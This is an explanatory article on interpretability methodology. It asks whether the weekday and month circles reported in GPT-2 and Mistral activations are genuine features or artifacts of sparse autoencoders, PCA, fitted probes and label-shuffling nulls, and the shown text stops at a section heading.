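# Are the multidimensional features found in language models genuine or artifacts of the method?

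## What a multidimensional feature is and what it means to call one genuine

A multidimensional feature is a property of text that a language model represents with two or more numbers taken together, where one number would not be enough. The standard example is the day of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available models, represent the weekdays in order around a circle, and the months in the same way. Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, had commonly worked on the assumption that each concept has a single direction of its own, and the finding conflicted with that assumption. However, some of the shapes researchers report might also appear in random data or in plain word counts. Whether a shape counts as genuine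 depends a good deal on the definition of "genuine".

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token in the text. In the smallest version of GPT-2, this vector has 768 entries, so the activation on "Tuesday" in "See you on Tuesday" is a point in a 768-dimensional space. The same word in another sentence gives a somewhat different point.

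A single entry of an activation vector seldom means much. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treated directions in activation space as the meaningful units. Suppose direction W₁ represents French text and W₂ represents questions. The activation on a word in a French question then contains x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two features. A later layer can recover x₁, at least roughly, by projecting the activation onto W₁.

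Only 768 directions in such a space can be mutually perpendicular, and a model has far more than 768 features to represent. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. It is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many *almost* perpendicular directions, and because most features are absent most of the time. The drawback is interference, in which an active feature also registers weakly on the directions of other features. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged the five directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbouring direction.

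The five features in that experiment were unrelated, yet their directions were evenly spaced around a circle. So an evenly spaced ring in a plane is not, on its own, evidence of a cyclical concept.

### Why a weekday might take two dimensions

A line with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7 puts Sunday six steps from Monday, although Monday comes right after it. No arrangement on a line gives all seven pairs of neighbouring days the same distance, but a circle can. If the days of the week are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, day k can have the coordinates (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), which space the days evenly around the circle. "Three days later" is then a turn of about 154 degrees from any starting day. Both coordinates are needed, because the cosine is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and only the sine (0.78 for Tuesday, −0.78 for Sunday) tells them apart.

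A model could represent the weekdays with seven separate directions, one for each day, instead of a circle. These would identify the day just as well, but they would take up more dimensions and have no built-in order.

Engels and colleagues define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a vector of d numbers to every input on which the feature is active. They extend superposition to these features by writing an activation as a sum of terms V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, where each fᵢ is the vector for one feature and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into the model's activation space. For a weekday circle in GPT-2, V would have 768 rows and two columns. A single direction is the special case in which V has one column.

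A multidimensional representation can still be linear. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, acknowledged that the earlier definition of a linear representation had combined two claims, that features have one dimension and that they behave linearly. Linear behaviour requires that features combine by addition and that a feature grows stronger by scaling. A circle can satisfy both requirements. Each weekday is then a ray from the origin at its own angle, and a stronger "Tuesday" lies further out along the same ray. Researchers still disagree about whether the plane or the single ray is the natural unit.

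### The tools that turn up the shapes

Nobody can look at 768 dimensions directly, so researchers use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. For the heights and arm spans of a thousand people, the first component is roughly overall size, and the second, much smaller one is how long or short a person's arms are for their height. Researchers can project activations on weekday names onto the planes PCA gives and look for a circle, but PCA also gives planes for pure noise. Conversely, Olah warns that a clean picture in the leading components may tempt people to dismiss the rest as noise, when the rest may be essential to the distances between the points.

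The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It measures how closely the vectors align, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Two directions drawn at random in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it turns an activation h into a long list of mostly zero values, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), and then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimises

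‖h − ĥ‖² + α · L_reg(z),

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many latents (the entries of z) at once. Some variants drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few latents. The columns of W_dec are the decoder vectors. With invented numbers, the SAE might rebuild the activation on "Tuesday" as 4.0 times a decoder vector for Tuesday plus 1.2 times one for "word after a preposition", with thousands of other latents at zero.

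An SAE's dictionary consists of single directions, whatever the model contains. Two decoder vectors could span the plane containing the circle of weekdays, but most points on the circle would require both to be active, which the sparsity term penalizes. Engels and colleagues therefore expect an SAE to spread many vectors over the plane, and they look for circles among groups of decoder vectors with high cosine similarity.

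Activation patching changes a model's activations to see how its output changes, whereas PCA and SAEs only describe activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the model's activations on "The Louvre is in" are saved. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by the saved one, to test whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Copying an activation from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Passing one test does not imply passing the other. For example, if either of two components can produce the behaviour, corrupting only one of them leaves the behaviour intact.

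When the feature is a circle, the researcher overwrites only the part of the activation that lies in the circle's plane. If the model reads the day from that plane, moving Monday's point to Thursday's position should make the model complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday".

### Five claims in one word

Other fields have had similar trouble with the word "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. For example, the signals that leave the retina carry the identity of the object in view, which is useful, but not in a format that a simple readout could extract. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes information that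 a researcher can decode from information that enters a computation, and adds that any such inference depends partly on the method of measurement. For shapes in activation space, we need to distinguish five claims.

A circle is *beyond chance* if the same search would rarely find one as good in data with no circular structure. The size of the search matters because someone who checks several planes for each of a thousand groups of decoder vectors has looked at thousands of plots, and a few may look like rings by luck.

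A structure is *independent of the method* if a different procedure finds it too. The risk of an artifact is clearest when the procedure has the shape built in. Seven average activations in 768 dimensions, one for each weekday, will almost always be linearly independent, and if they are, some linear map sends them to any seven chosen points in the plane. A map can therefore be fitted to place the weekdays on a circle, or equally on a letter W. Testing the map on new examples helps, but not if every example of "Monday" looks much alike. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks, which assign random labels to word types, as a precaution against probes (simple readouts fitted to activations) that merely memorise words.

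SAEs raise the same worry in a milder form. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, identical except for the random seed, and counted a decoder vector as recurring in another run if that run had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Many vectors recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. But the vectors in that smaller group spanned much the same subspace from run to run. This is mildly encouraging for circles, since a plane could be stable even if the vectors inside it are not. However, all 96 runs used SAEs, so a bias common to SAEs would recur too.

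A feature is *irreducible* if it cannot be split into simpler features that vary independently or never occur together. Engels and colleagues define this condition formally. Suppose a model uses one direction to decide which of two cities lies further north and another to decide which lies further east. Plotted in that plane, the cities form a map. The map is not a chance pattern, and the model relies on it, but if the two coordinates vary independently, it is reducible to two one-dimensional features. Conversely, a ring that appears by chance in a long search may pass a test for irreducibility even if the model does not use it, because the test depends only on how the points are distributed. Engels and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based".

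Whether the model *uses the structure in computation* depends on its later layers. Suppose the weekdays form a perfect circle, in calendar order, in a plane that no later layer uses. Moving Monday's point to Thursday's place would then leave the output unchanged. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar case in vision models that count objects. A probe could read the count accurately from certain tokens in the final layer, although patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, by contrast, patching flipped the prediction where probes recovered little.

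A successful patch also leaves open how the model uses the feature. Hu and colleagues distinguish this causal role from causal relevance. If moving Monday's point to Thursday's place changes the answer to Saturday, the plane is causally relevant. But the model might produce that answer by rotating the point, or by using a lookup table with seven entries, which would work equally well if the seven points formed a zigzag.

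The lookup table also shows why *continuity* is a separate claim. A model might rely heavily on the seven corners of the ring even if the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday corresponds to nothing. Anthropic's updates suggest testing whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would favour one continuous feature over a collection of separate directions. But continuity doesn't establish that the model uses the feature, because a circle could have meaningful in-between points even if no later layer used it.

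The five claims are partly connected. If changing the contents of a plane reliably changes the model's answer, the plane is very unlikely to be an accident of how the data was plotted. But the change may work only because the seven points are distinct, and their arrangement in a circle may play no part.

### Where a shape comes from

Why a shape exists is a separate question from all five. Some months appear together in text more often than others, so a model trained to predict text, or even a simple table of word counts, could represent the months as a ring without doing any calendar arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that the geometry of both word-embedding models and transformers comes from a symmetry in how often pairs of tokens occur together.

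Such an explanation counts against the idea that the circle formed because it helps the model calculate dates. But the circle still reflects a real regularity in the text rather than chance, and a later layer could still use it, however it arose. Engels and colleagues also point to earlier work in which small networks trained only on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) formed circles and computed with them. Those circles came from the task itself, since the training data contained no prose.

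### What "random" leaves out

Testing whether a structure is beyond chance requires a null model, which is a way of generating data without the structure. The researcher runs the whole procedure on many such data sets and counts how often the result is at least as strong as the one from the real data. The procedure includes any selection, so if the researcher picked the best of ten planes for the real activations, they should also pick the best of ten for each generated data set.

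*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used the standard analysis of the time without correcting for the number of comparisons, and some regions of the salmon's brain seemed to respond. Testing against a null can take little compute, since the smallest p-value that B null runs can give is 1/(B + 1), so 20 runs are enough to get below 0.05.

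The harder part is deciding what the random data should have in common with the real data.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | The number of points and dimensions | All other structure, including the uneven spread of real activations | Whether the procedure makes the shape out of nothing |
| Noise with matched covariance | The mean, and how far the points spread in each direction | Clusters, rings, curves | Whether the shape exceeds what the spread implies |
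| Shuffled labels | Every activation in its place | The link between points and names | Whether the names fall in a meaningful order |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the input text | Whatever the model learned | Whether training produced the shape |

Suppose the activations for the weekdays form a ring that is equally wide in both directions. Gaussian noise with the same covariance forms a round blob that is densest in the middle, so the ring's hollow centre is evidence against this null, but its round outline is not. Shuffling the labels gives a second null, which keeps the same ring but jumbles the days on it. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), which uses label shuffling as the null for a decoding test, notes that it preserves the full distribution of the representations while breaking any relationship with the labels. Beating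 this second null can show that Tuesday's place next to Wednesday is not due to chance, but it cannot show that there is a ring.

Different nulls can give very different baselines. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.698 between the leading subspaces of models from different families. The overlap is 0.025 under a null that shuffles words, and 0.636 under one that preserves how far each word moves and randomises only the direction.

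A stricter null is not necessarily the right one. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) points out that noise with matched covariance inherits directions of variance that the categories may have created. If so, the null already contains part of the structure being tested, and the excess over it is only a lower bound on what the model learned.

"Untrained network" can also mean several things. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared three versions: one with all the weights redrawn at random, one with all redrawn except the embeddings and unembeddings (the vectors that link tokens to the network's input and output), and one with the weights saved before the first training step. In all three, every "Monday" still enters the network as the same vector, so its activations can cluster without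 any learning. If the trained embeddings are kept and already contain a weekday circle, the supposedly random network may well pass it on. As a separate control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained network fresh noise at each occurrence of a token, which removes even the word's identity.

All four nulls test the shape, so a circle that differs from all of them may still be one the model doesn't use. Interventions can test whether the model uses it, but they need their own comparisons, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how causal methods have also produced plausible explanations for random networks. For a patched circle, one obvious comparison is an edit of the same size in another plane.

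## The weekday and month circles and the odds of finding them by chance

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles through a wide search. They automatically sorted tens of thousands of decoder vectors into groups, looked at plots for hundreds of the groups, and picked out the ones that seemed interesting. They did not start from the seven days and look for a circle. The odds of such a search finding a good-looking ring by chance depend on the details of the search.

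### From decoder vectors to a plot

For GPT-2, the researchers began with about 25,000 decoder vectors from an SAE that another researcher, Joseph Bloom, had trained on layer 7. They compared the vectors pair by pair and applied spectral clustering, a standard method that divides items into groups using the eigenvectors of their similarity matrix. They chose the number of groups themselves, as this method requires, and set it to 1,000.

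They then took one group at a time. They ran the SAE over a large set of activations, switched off every latent outside the group, and rebuilt each activation from what was left:

r = Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents i in the group,

where zᵢ is the strength of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder vector. They ignored tokens on which no latent in the group was active. Finally, they ran PCA on the vectors r and looked at the first four components. In one group the weekdays stood around a circle in calendar order. Two other groups showed the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order in a similar way.

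The circle usually lies in the second and third components. Engels and colleagues call the first an "intensity" direction because it tracks how strongly the group responds to a token. Points with stronger responses lie further from the centre of the circle, so the whole shape is closer to a cone, which looks like a circle when viewed along its axis. For the years, they plotted components 3 and 4 instead.

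Engels and colleagues used a different procedure for Mistral 7B, because spectral clustering could not easily handle its SAE's 65,536 decoder vectors. They linked each vector to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, removed links below 0.5, and treated every connected set as a group. Chains of neighbours can join a whole ring into one group this way, even if vectors on opposite sides of it are not similar. The procedure produced about 2,700 groups for layer 8, and they inspected about 2,000 of them. They found the days and months again, but nothing else that was obviously interesting and irreducible.

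The researchers had also tried the method on artificial data containing two circles in perpendicular planes, and it recovered both almost exactly. This shows that the method can find real circles, but not how often it finds circles where none exist, because all of the artificial data sets contained circles. The researchers had also set the clustering to look for two groups, the correct number.

### How irreducible is the weekday plane?

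Engels and colleagues call a feature f reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, in either of two ways, and irreducible otherwise. The feature is *separable* if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as with latitude and longitude. It is a *mixture* if its distribution consists of two pieces that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions because b is always zero there. Dog breed is a mixture if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

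Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one coordinate gives about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. In practice, they rotate the plane through 1,000 angles and estimate I at each angle by counting points in a 40-by-40 grid. A low S means that from some angle the two coordinates look independent.

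The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. This amounts to laying a thin strip across the plane and moving it until it covers as many points as possible. With ε = 0.1, the strip extends to a tenth of the typical size of v·f + c on either side. A high M means that many of the points lie almost on one line.

So an irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. Engels and colleagues give values for the weekday plane and for several synthetic clouds of points. The heptagon values in the table were calculated for comparison, with each day treated as a single exact point and all seven days as equally common.

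| Cloud of points | S (bits) | M (ε = 0.1) | S × (1 − M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, irreducible | 2.68 | 0.18 | 2.20 |
| Seven exact points on a regular heptagon | 1.95 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| GPT-2 weekdays, components 2 and 3 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Synthetic, reducible as a mixture | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Synthetic, separable | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

A ring of discrete points, such as the weekdays, can be irreducible only by degree. Even a perfect heptagon is reducible under the strict definition, because a line through any two of its corners contains 2/7 of the data and misses the rest, which makes the data a mixture. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of irreducibility is "possibly subjective".

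The separable cloud in the bottom row should have S = 0, but it scores 0.12 bits. This is probably because counting a limited number of points in a grid of 1,600 cells makes even independent coordinates look slightly related. By a standard approximation, the error is about 0.1 bits for 10,000 points and larger for fewer points. So unless all groups have the same number of points, those that respond to rare tokens get a higher S simply because they have fewer points.

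To rank the 1,000 GPT-2 groups, Engels and colleagues averaged each index over four planes (components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5) and multiplied S by 1 − M. The weekdays ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. They also ranked the groups by each index separately and took the better of the two ranks. This put the weekdays 8th, the months 105th and the years 12th, so the months' rank depends a good deal on how one combines the indices.

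If the ranks were random, three groups chosen in advance would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries. But Engels and colleagues chose these three by eye because they looked like rings, a shape that scores well on the indices. Even in a thousand groups of pure noise, the ones that looked most like rings would probably rank high. The ranking also only compares the weekdays with other groups from the same SAE, so some group would come ninth even if all of them were poor. Since Engels and colleagues report no scores for groups made from noise, the ranking can't rule out that the circle arose by chance.

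### What the choices could produce

Some of the shape may come from the procedure. Clustering by cosine similarity collects vectors that point in roughly the same direction, and an SAE only adds them with positive weights, so the rebuilt activations will tend to fan out from the origin in a cone. If the SAE had one decoder vector for each day, all equally similar to one another, the days would form seven spokes around a centre, in no particular order, when viewed along the direction the vectors share.

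Leaving out inactive tokens also helps to clear the middle of the ring. When every latent in the group is zero, the rebuilt activation is the zero vector, which is the tip of the cone and falls near the centre of the circle. Dropping these tokens is reasonable because the feature is absent from them, but it makes a hollow centre less surprising.

The clustering settings seem less of a worry. For Mistral, Engels and colleagues varied the similarity cutoff and the number of neighbours and checked whether any group still matched the weekday group. A very low cutoff merged all the vectors into one group and a very high one separated them, but the weekday group remained across a fairly wide range in between. The number of neighbours hardly mattered. The circle is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular setting, although Engels and colleagues didn't count how many meaningless rings appeared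 at the other settings.

The choice of plane and the selection by eye are more serious problems. Engels and colleagues say they plotted the components that showed the circles most clearly. They also looked at about 500 of the GPT-2 groups and 2,000 of the Mistral groups, enough for some rings to appear by chance.

The calendar order is much harder to explain this way. The SAE, the clustering and the PCA used no information about which day follows which, so if the procedure had made the ring round, the days should still be jumbled around it.

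### The odds of calendar order

Suppose the seven days of the week are arranged around a centre in random order. Going clockwise from Monday, the other six days can come in 6! = 720 orders. Two of these follow the calendar, one forwards and one backwards, so the probability of getting calendar order by chance is 2/720, or 1 in 360. For the twelve months, it is 2/11!, or about 1 in 20 million.

Having several planes to choose from raises these odds. With four planes, the probability that at least one shows the weekdays in order by chance is at most 4/360, or 1 in 90, even if the planes are related to each other. With all six pairs of the first four components, the limit would be 1 in 60. The published circles come from layer 7 of GPT-2, but there were SAEs for every layer. If the researchers had been free to pick the best of 12 layers with four planes each, the limit would be 48/360, or about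 1 in 8.

The 1,000 groups don't multiply the odds in the same way, because only a few of them can consist of weekdays. The number of groups would matter if almost every group contained words with a familiar cyclical order, but very few sets of words have one. Small sets call for particular caution, because even the four seasons would fall in order by chance one time in three. A ring of seasons on its own would therefore be almost no evidence of a genuine feature.

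None of this makes much difference for the months. Even if all 2,000 groups inspected in Mistral had been sets of months in random positions, with four planes to look at for each, the chance of finding at least one in calendar order would be at most about 1 in 2,500. The weekday circle in GPT-2 is much less certain on its own, but the same search also found the months, and a different clustering method found both circles again in a different model.

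Mistral's weekday and month groups also contain regions that nobody was looking for. The weekday group has one for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and the month group has one for "winter" between December and January. A word placed at random would land in the right gap about one time in seven for the days and one in twelve for the months. Even *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), which doubts that the arcs between neighbouring days mean anything, describes the weekdays as "a striking circular arrangement".

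So the calendar order is very unlikely to be an accident. But the calculation only considers chance arrangements in which the positions have nothing to do with the names, so it doesn't rule out word statistics as the cause. It also doesn't test whether the ring is closed, since days spread along a horseshoe, with a wide gap between Sunday and Monday, would also be in calendar order around its centre.

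### Why a fitted circle shows so little

Engels and colleagues also found a circle by a second method, which they used in experiments that changed the model's activations. They took 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven days and seven durations. They reduced the activations on the day's name to their first five principal components, then fitted a linear map from these components to the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) for day k.

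A good fit here is weak evidence of a circle. For simplicity, suppose each day has a single average activation, and these seven averages are random. The cosines of the seven days sum to zero, so they form a vector in a six-dimensional space. A probe with five components can reproduce any vector in a five-dimensional part of that space. On average, this part captures 5/6 of the squared length of the cosine vector, and the same is true for the sines. The expected R², the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

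This also holds for a fixed set of seven points, averaged over all the ways of naming them. The calendar order will typically fit well, but so will other orders, such as one that begins Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Sunday. With six components, every order fits perfectly. For the twelve months, five components give an expected R² of 5/11, or 0.45, so a very good fit is more informative for months than for weekdays.

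Testing the probe on new prompts with the same seven days is a weak check. Fitting the map on six days and predicting the seventh would be a stronger one. With five components, the map can place any six points anywhere, but the missing day will land in its gap in the circle only if the activations have the right arrangement.

Engels and colleagues used the probe to choose a plane for their interventions, which are a separate kind of evidence, and they also found circles without it. When they projected the Mistral activations for these prompts onto the plane they had found by clustering, the days formed a circle there as well. Circles also appeared in the first two principal components at many, but not all, layers of Mistral and Llama 3 8B.

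### Shuffling samples and permuting names

Many researchers check a result like this by shuffling the labels, in one of two quite different ways. If there are 700 activations, 100 for each weekday, one can shuffle the 700 labels individually, so that the activations on "Monday" end up with a mixture of all seven labels. Or one can permute the seven names, so that every "Monday" becomes, say, "Thursday" and every "Thursday" becomes "Sunday".

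Shuffling the day labels sample by sample tests whether the activations encode the day at all. Permuting the seven day names keeps each day's activations grouped together, so it tests whether the days are in the right order.

Shuffling the labels sample by sample can give a very different result from permuting the seven weekday names. If the 700 activations form seven tight clusters in random places, with no calendar structure, a probe from five components to a circle will still reach an average R² of about 0.83. Shuffling the labels sample by sample lowers the expected R² to 5/699, or about 0.007, so the real labels appear to fit far better than chance even though there is no circle. Permuting the seven names instead leaves the average R² at 0.83, which shows that the calendar order fits no better than a typical ordering.

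Each shuffle suits a different kind of claim. *ParaGeo* (2026), which studies tone and manner in speech, tests whether each manner of speaking has a consistent effect across sentences. It shuffles the labels separately within each sentence because one permutation for all of them "would only rename classes". Renaming does not change a classifier's accuracy, so it would be useless in that test, but it is the right change for testing a claim about order.

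Other nulls target the geometry more directly. For its geometric measures, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* keeps the labels fixed and shuffles the coordinates of the activation vectors, with a different shuffle for each condition. Applied to weekdays, this would keep each day's activations together but scramble the directions between days, so a ring would disappear while a classifier could still tell the days apart.

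A permutation test on seven names can reach only modest significance. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to assign the names, but 14 of them give the same ring because it can start at any of seven points and run in either direction. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 14/5,040, again 1 in 360, and running more random permutations cannot lower it.

### The shuffle in supervised multi-dimensional scaling

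Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method for comparing different shapes on the same activations. Their prompts contain sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and each date becomes a number y between 0 for 1 January and 1 for 31 December. The user first chooses a shape. For a circle, the distance between two dates is

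d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), with δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|,

which is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. The method works out coordinates with these distances, fits a linear map W from the activations to the coordinates, and checks the map on examples that it held back. The error, called stress, is

Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

They report −log(stress), so a higher score is better.

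Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels as a control. In three small models, this lowered the score for a circle of dates by 0.93 to 2.08, leaving it between 0.81 and 1.00. Points placed at random around a circle would score about 0.97, so the method found essentially nothing in the shuffled data. They conclude that the method does not force a structure onto data that has none.

They don't specify whether they shuffled samples or names, but another of their results suggests they most likely shuffled samples. In a task about seasons, the best shape was a set of clusters that are all equally far apart, and its score fell by between 4.5 and 7.2 after the shuffle. If they had only renamed the seasons, so that every "spring" became "autumn", the distances between the clusters would have been the same and the score would hardly have changed. The shuffle must therefore have mixed samples from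 different seasons.

For the dates, the control shows that the activations contain information about when in the year a date falls. This is not trivial, since there were 365 possible dates and at most 500 activations, and the map had to work on examples it hadn't seen. But information about the month alone could produce this result. If a model had twelve separate clusters for the months, in no order, a linear map from thousands of dimensions could send them to the right places on a circle, and new dates in January would land near the other January dates. The map would then do much better with the real labels than with shuffled ones.

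Shuffling the month names and refitting the map would not help much either, because such a flexible map can fit a wrong order almost as well as the right one. Holding out whole months from the fit would be a better test, as with the weekday probe.

Comparing shapes is more useful for deciding whether the dates form a circle. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circle scored 2.27 on the dates, a semicircle 2.15, a straight line 1.85 and equally spaced clusters 0.46. The semicircle is the most interesting alternative because it keeps the dates in order but does not join December to January. The circle scored higher than the semicircle in all seven models for which Tiblias and colleagues ran this comparison, but only by 0.07 to 0.23.

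They found that ordinary cross-validation often could not separate the leading shapes, so they used 500 random resamples of the data, which gave clear statistical differences. This is less convincing than it sounds, because researchers can draw as many resamples as they like, which makes small differences significant without adding any data. The circle also scored best in all seven models, which is more reassuring, even though three of them are earlier versions of others on the list.

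### A permutation test in *Context Is King*

David and Fomin (2026) do permute the names in their significance test in *Context Is King*. They told models that the usual calendar no longer applied and that the only valid order was a scrambled one, for example one starting with Wednesday and then Monday. They took an average activation for each day from the end of the prompt, subtracted the mean of the seven, and measured the distance between every pair. They then calculated the rank correlation between these 21 distances and the number of steps between the days on a ring in the scrambled order.

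They do not fit a map to the activations for this test, so the method cannot force the days into the order they ask for. For the null distribution, they kept the seven average activations fixed and randomly reassigned the day names among them, 2,000 times for each of ten scrambled orders. All ten orders passed, with p-values of at most 0.005 for Gemma-31B and 0.008 for Qwen-27B. For sets of twelve, such as the months and the hours on a clock, none of the random permutations did as well as the imposed order, which gives p < 0.001.

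The values are higher for the days because there are only seven points. When David and Fomin compared one scrambled order in Gemma-31B with all 5,040 possible orders, it tied for first place, with 15 orders sharing the top score. Fourteen of those are the same ring with a different starting point or direction. The remaining tie is possible because days on a ring of seven can only be one, two or three steps apart, so the ranking is fairly coarse.

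These p-values are for the order in the prompt, not the ordinary calendar circle. When David and Fomin gave no special instructions, the correlation with the normal order was about 0.6 to 0.8 for weekdays, months and clock hours, but only about 0.3 for zodiac signs. The same permutation test would work for the ordinary weekday circle. It uses all the distances at once, so nobody would have to choose a plane.

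The results do show that, at least in these models, a ring of weekdays can be something other than an accident or a copy of word statistics, because the scrambled orders were random and the models could only have got them from the prompt. Smaller models adapted less to the scrambled order. In Qwen-9B, the correlation was 0.44 with the normal order and 0.10 with the scrambled one. The order also depended on the position in the sentence. In Gemma-31B, the activation on the day's own name still followed the normal calendar, while activations towards the end of the sentence followed the scrambled order.

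David and Fomin also measured how many dimensions the seven days effectively occupy, using a formula that gives 2 for a perfect flat ring and 6 for seven points equally far apart. For the ordinary weekdays, the formula gave 4.8 in Gemma-31B and 5.0 in Qwen-27B. So although the days are in calendar order, most of what distinguishes them in these two models probably lies outside any single plane, and a plot of the circle leaves it out.

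## Clusters of decoder vectors compared with noise

Engels and colleagues grouped Mistral's decoder vectors with a similarity cutoff of 0.5, which could have left no groups if the vectors had no real clusters. For GPT-2 they used spectral clustering, which would have returned 1,000 groups even from noise.

### Random vectors

The cosine similarity of two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. A set of 24,576 such vectors, about as many as there are decoder vectors in the GPT-2 SAE, contains about 302 million pairs, but the largest cosine will typically be only about 0.21. A typical vector's nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.15, which is an angle of more than 80 degrees.

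A cutoff of 0.5 is almost 14 standard deviations from zero. The probability that any of the 302 million pairs of random vectors reaches it is below 1 in 10⁴⁰, so the threshold method finds no groups among them. In Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine among 65,536 random vectors would be about 0.1. Engels and colleagues found about 2,700 groups among Mistral's decoder vectors with a cutoff of 0.5, so those vectors are not random directions.

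Spectral clustering set to find 1,000 groups would divide the random vectors into 1,000 groups averaging about 25 vectors each, and the vectors in each group would be nearly perpendicular to one another. Dividing GPT-2's decoder vectors into 1,000 groups is therefore no evidence of structure, and one has to examine the groups to see whether their members belong together.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts how many principal components are needed to capture 80% of the variance in each cluster of more than three decoder vectors from published SAEs of GPT-2 and Mistral. The median ratio of cluster size to this count was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral, which the paper presents as a sign that several latents share a low-dimensional structure.

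However, unrelated vectors also give a ratio above 1. With 25 perpendicular unit vectors, subtracting the mean leaves 24 dimensions with equal variance, and 20 of them are enough to cover 80% of the total, so the ratio is 1.25. For six vectors it is 1.5. The reported ratios are higher, especially for GPT-2, but they exceed these values by less than they exceed 1.

### A shared direction

Real decoder vectors may all lean the same way, for example because the activations have a large average that every latent helps to rebuild. To see what this does to the threshold method, let each decoder vector be

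dᵢ = √ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · uᵢ,

where m is a unit vector common to all of them and the uᵢ are random unit vectors perpendicular to m. The cosine similarity of two decoder vectors is then ρ + (1 − ρ) uᵢ·uⱼ. There are still no concepts in this data, but the average cosine is now ρ instead of zero. For 24,576 vectors in 768 dimensions and a cutoff of 0.5, the number of links changes as follows.

| Average cosine ρ | Links at a cutoff of 0.5 |
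|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.35 | Almost certainly none |
| 0.40 | About 500 in total |
| 0.45 | About 140 for each vector |
| 0.50 | Half of all pairs |

The graph becomes connected over a narrow range of ρ. At ρ = 0.40, most vectors have no links, and the rest mostly form isolated pairs. At 0.45, nearly all of them belong to one group. Linking each vector only to its two nearest neighbours, as Engels and colleagues did, reduces the number of links but would probably still leave nearly all the vectors connected.

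A single shared direction is a poor explanation for Mistral's groups because it would produce many small groups only in a narrow range of cutoffs, whereas the weekday group survived over a fairly wide range. It is also easy to remove by subtracting the average decoder vector before calculating the cosines. Several shared directions, each common to a different set of latents, would be harder to remove. For instance, all the latents that respond to the first word of a sentence might share a direction and form a group for that reason alone.

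### An elongated cloud

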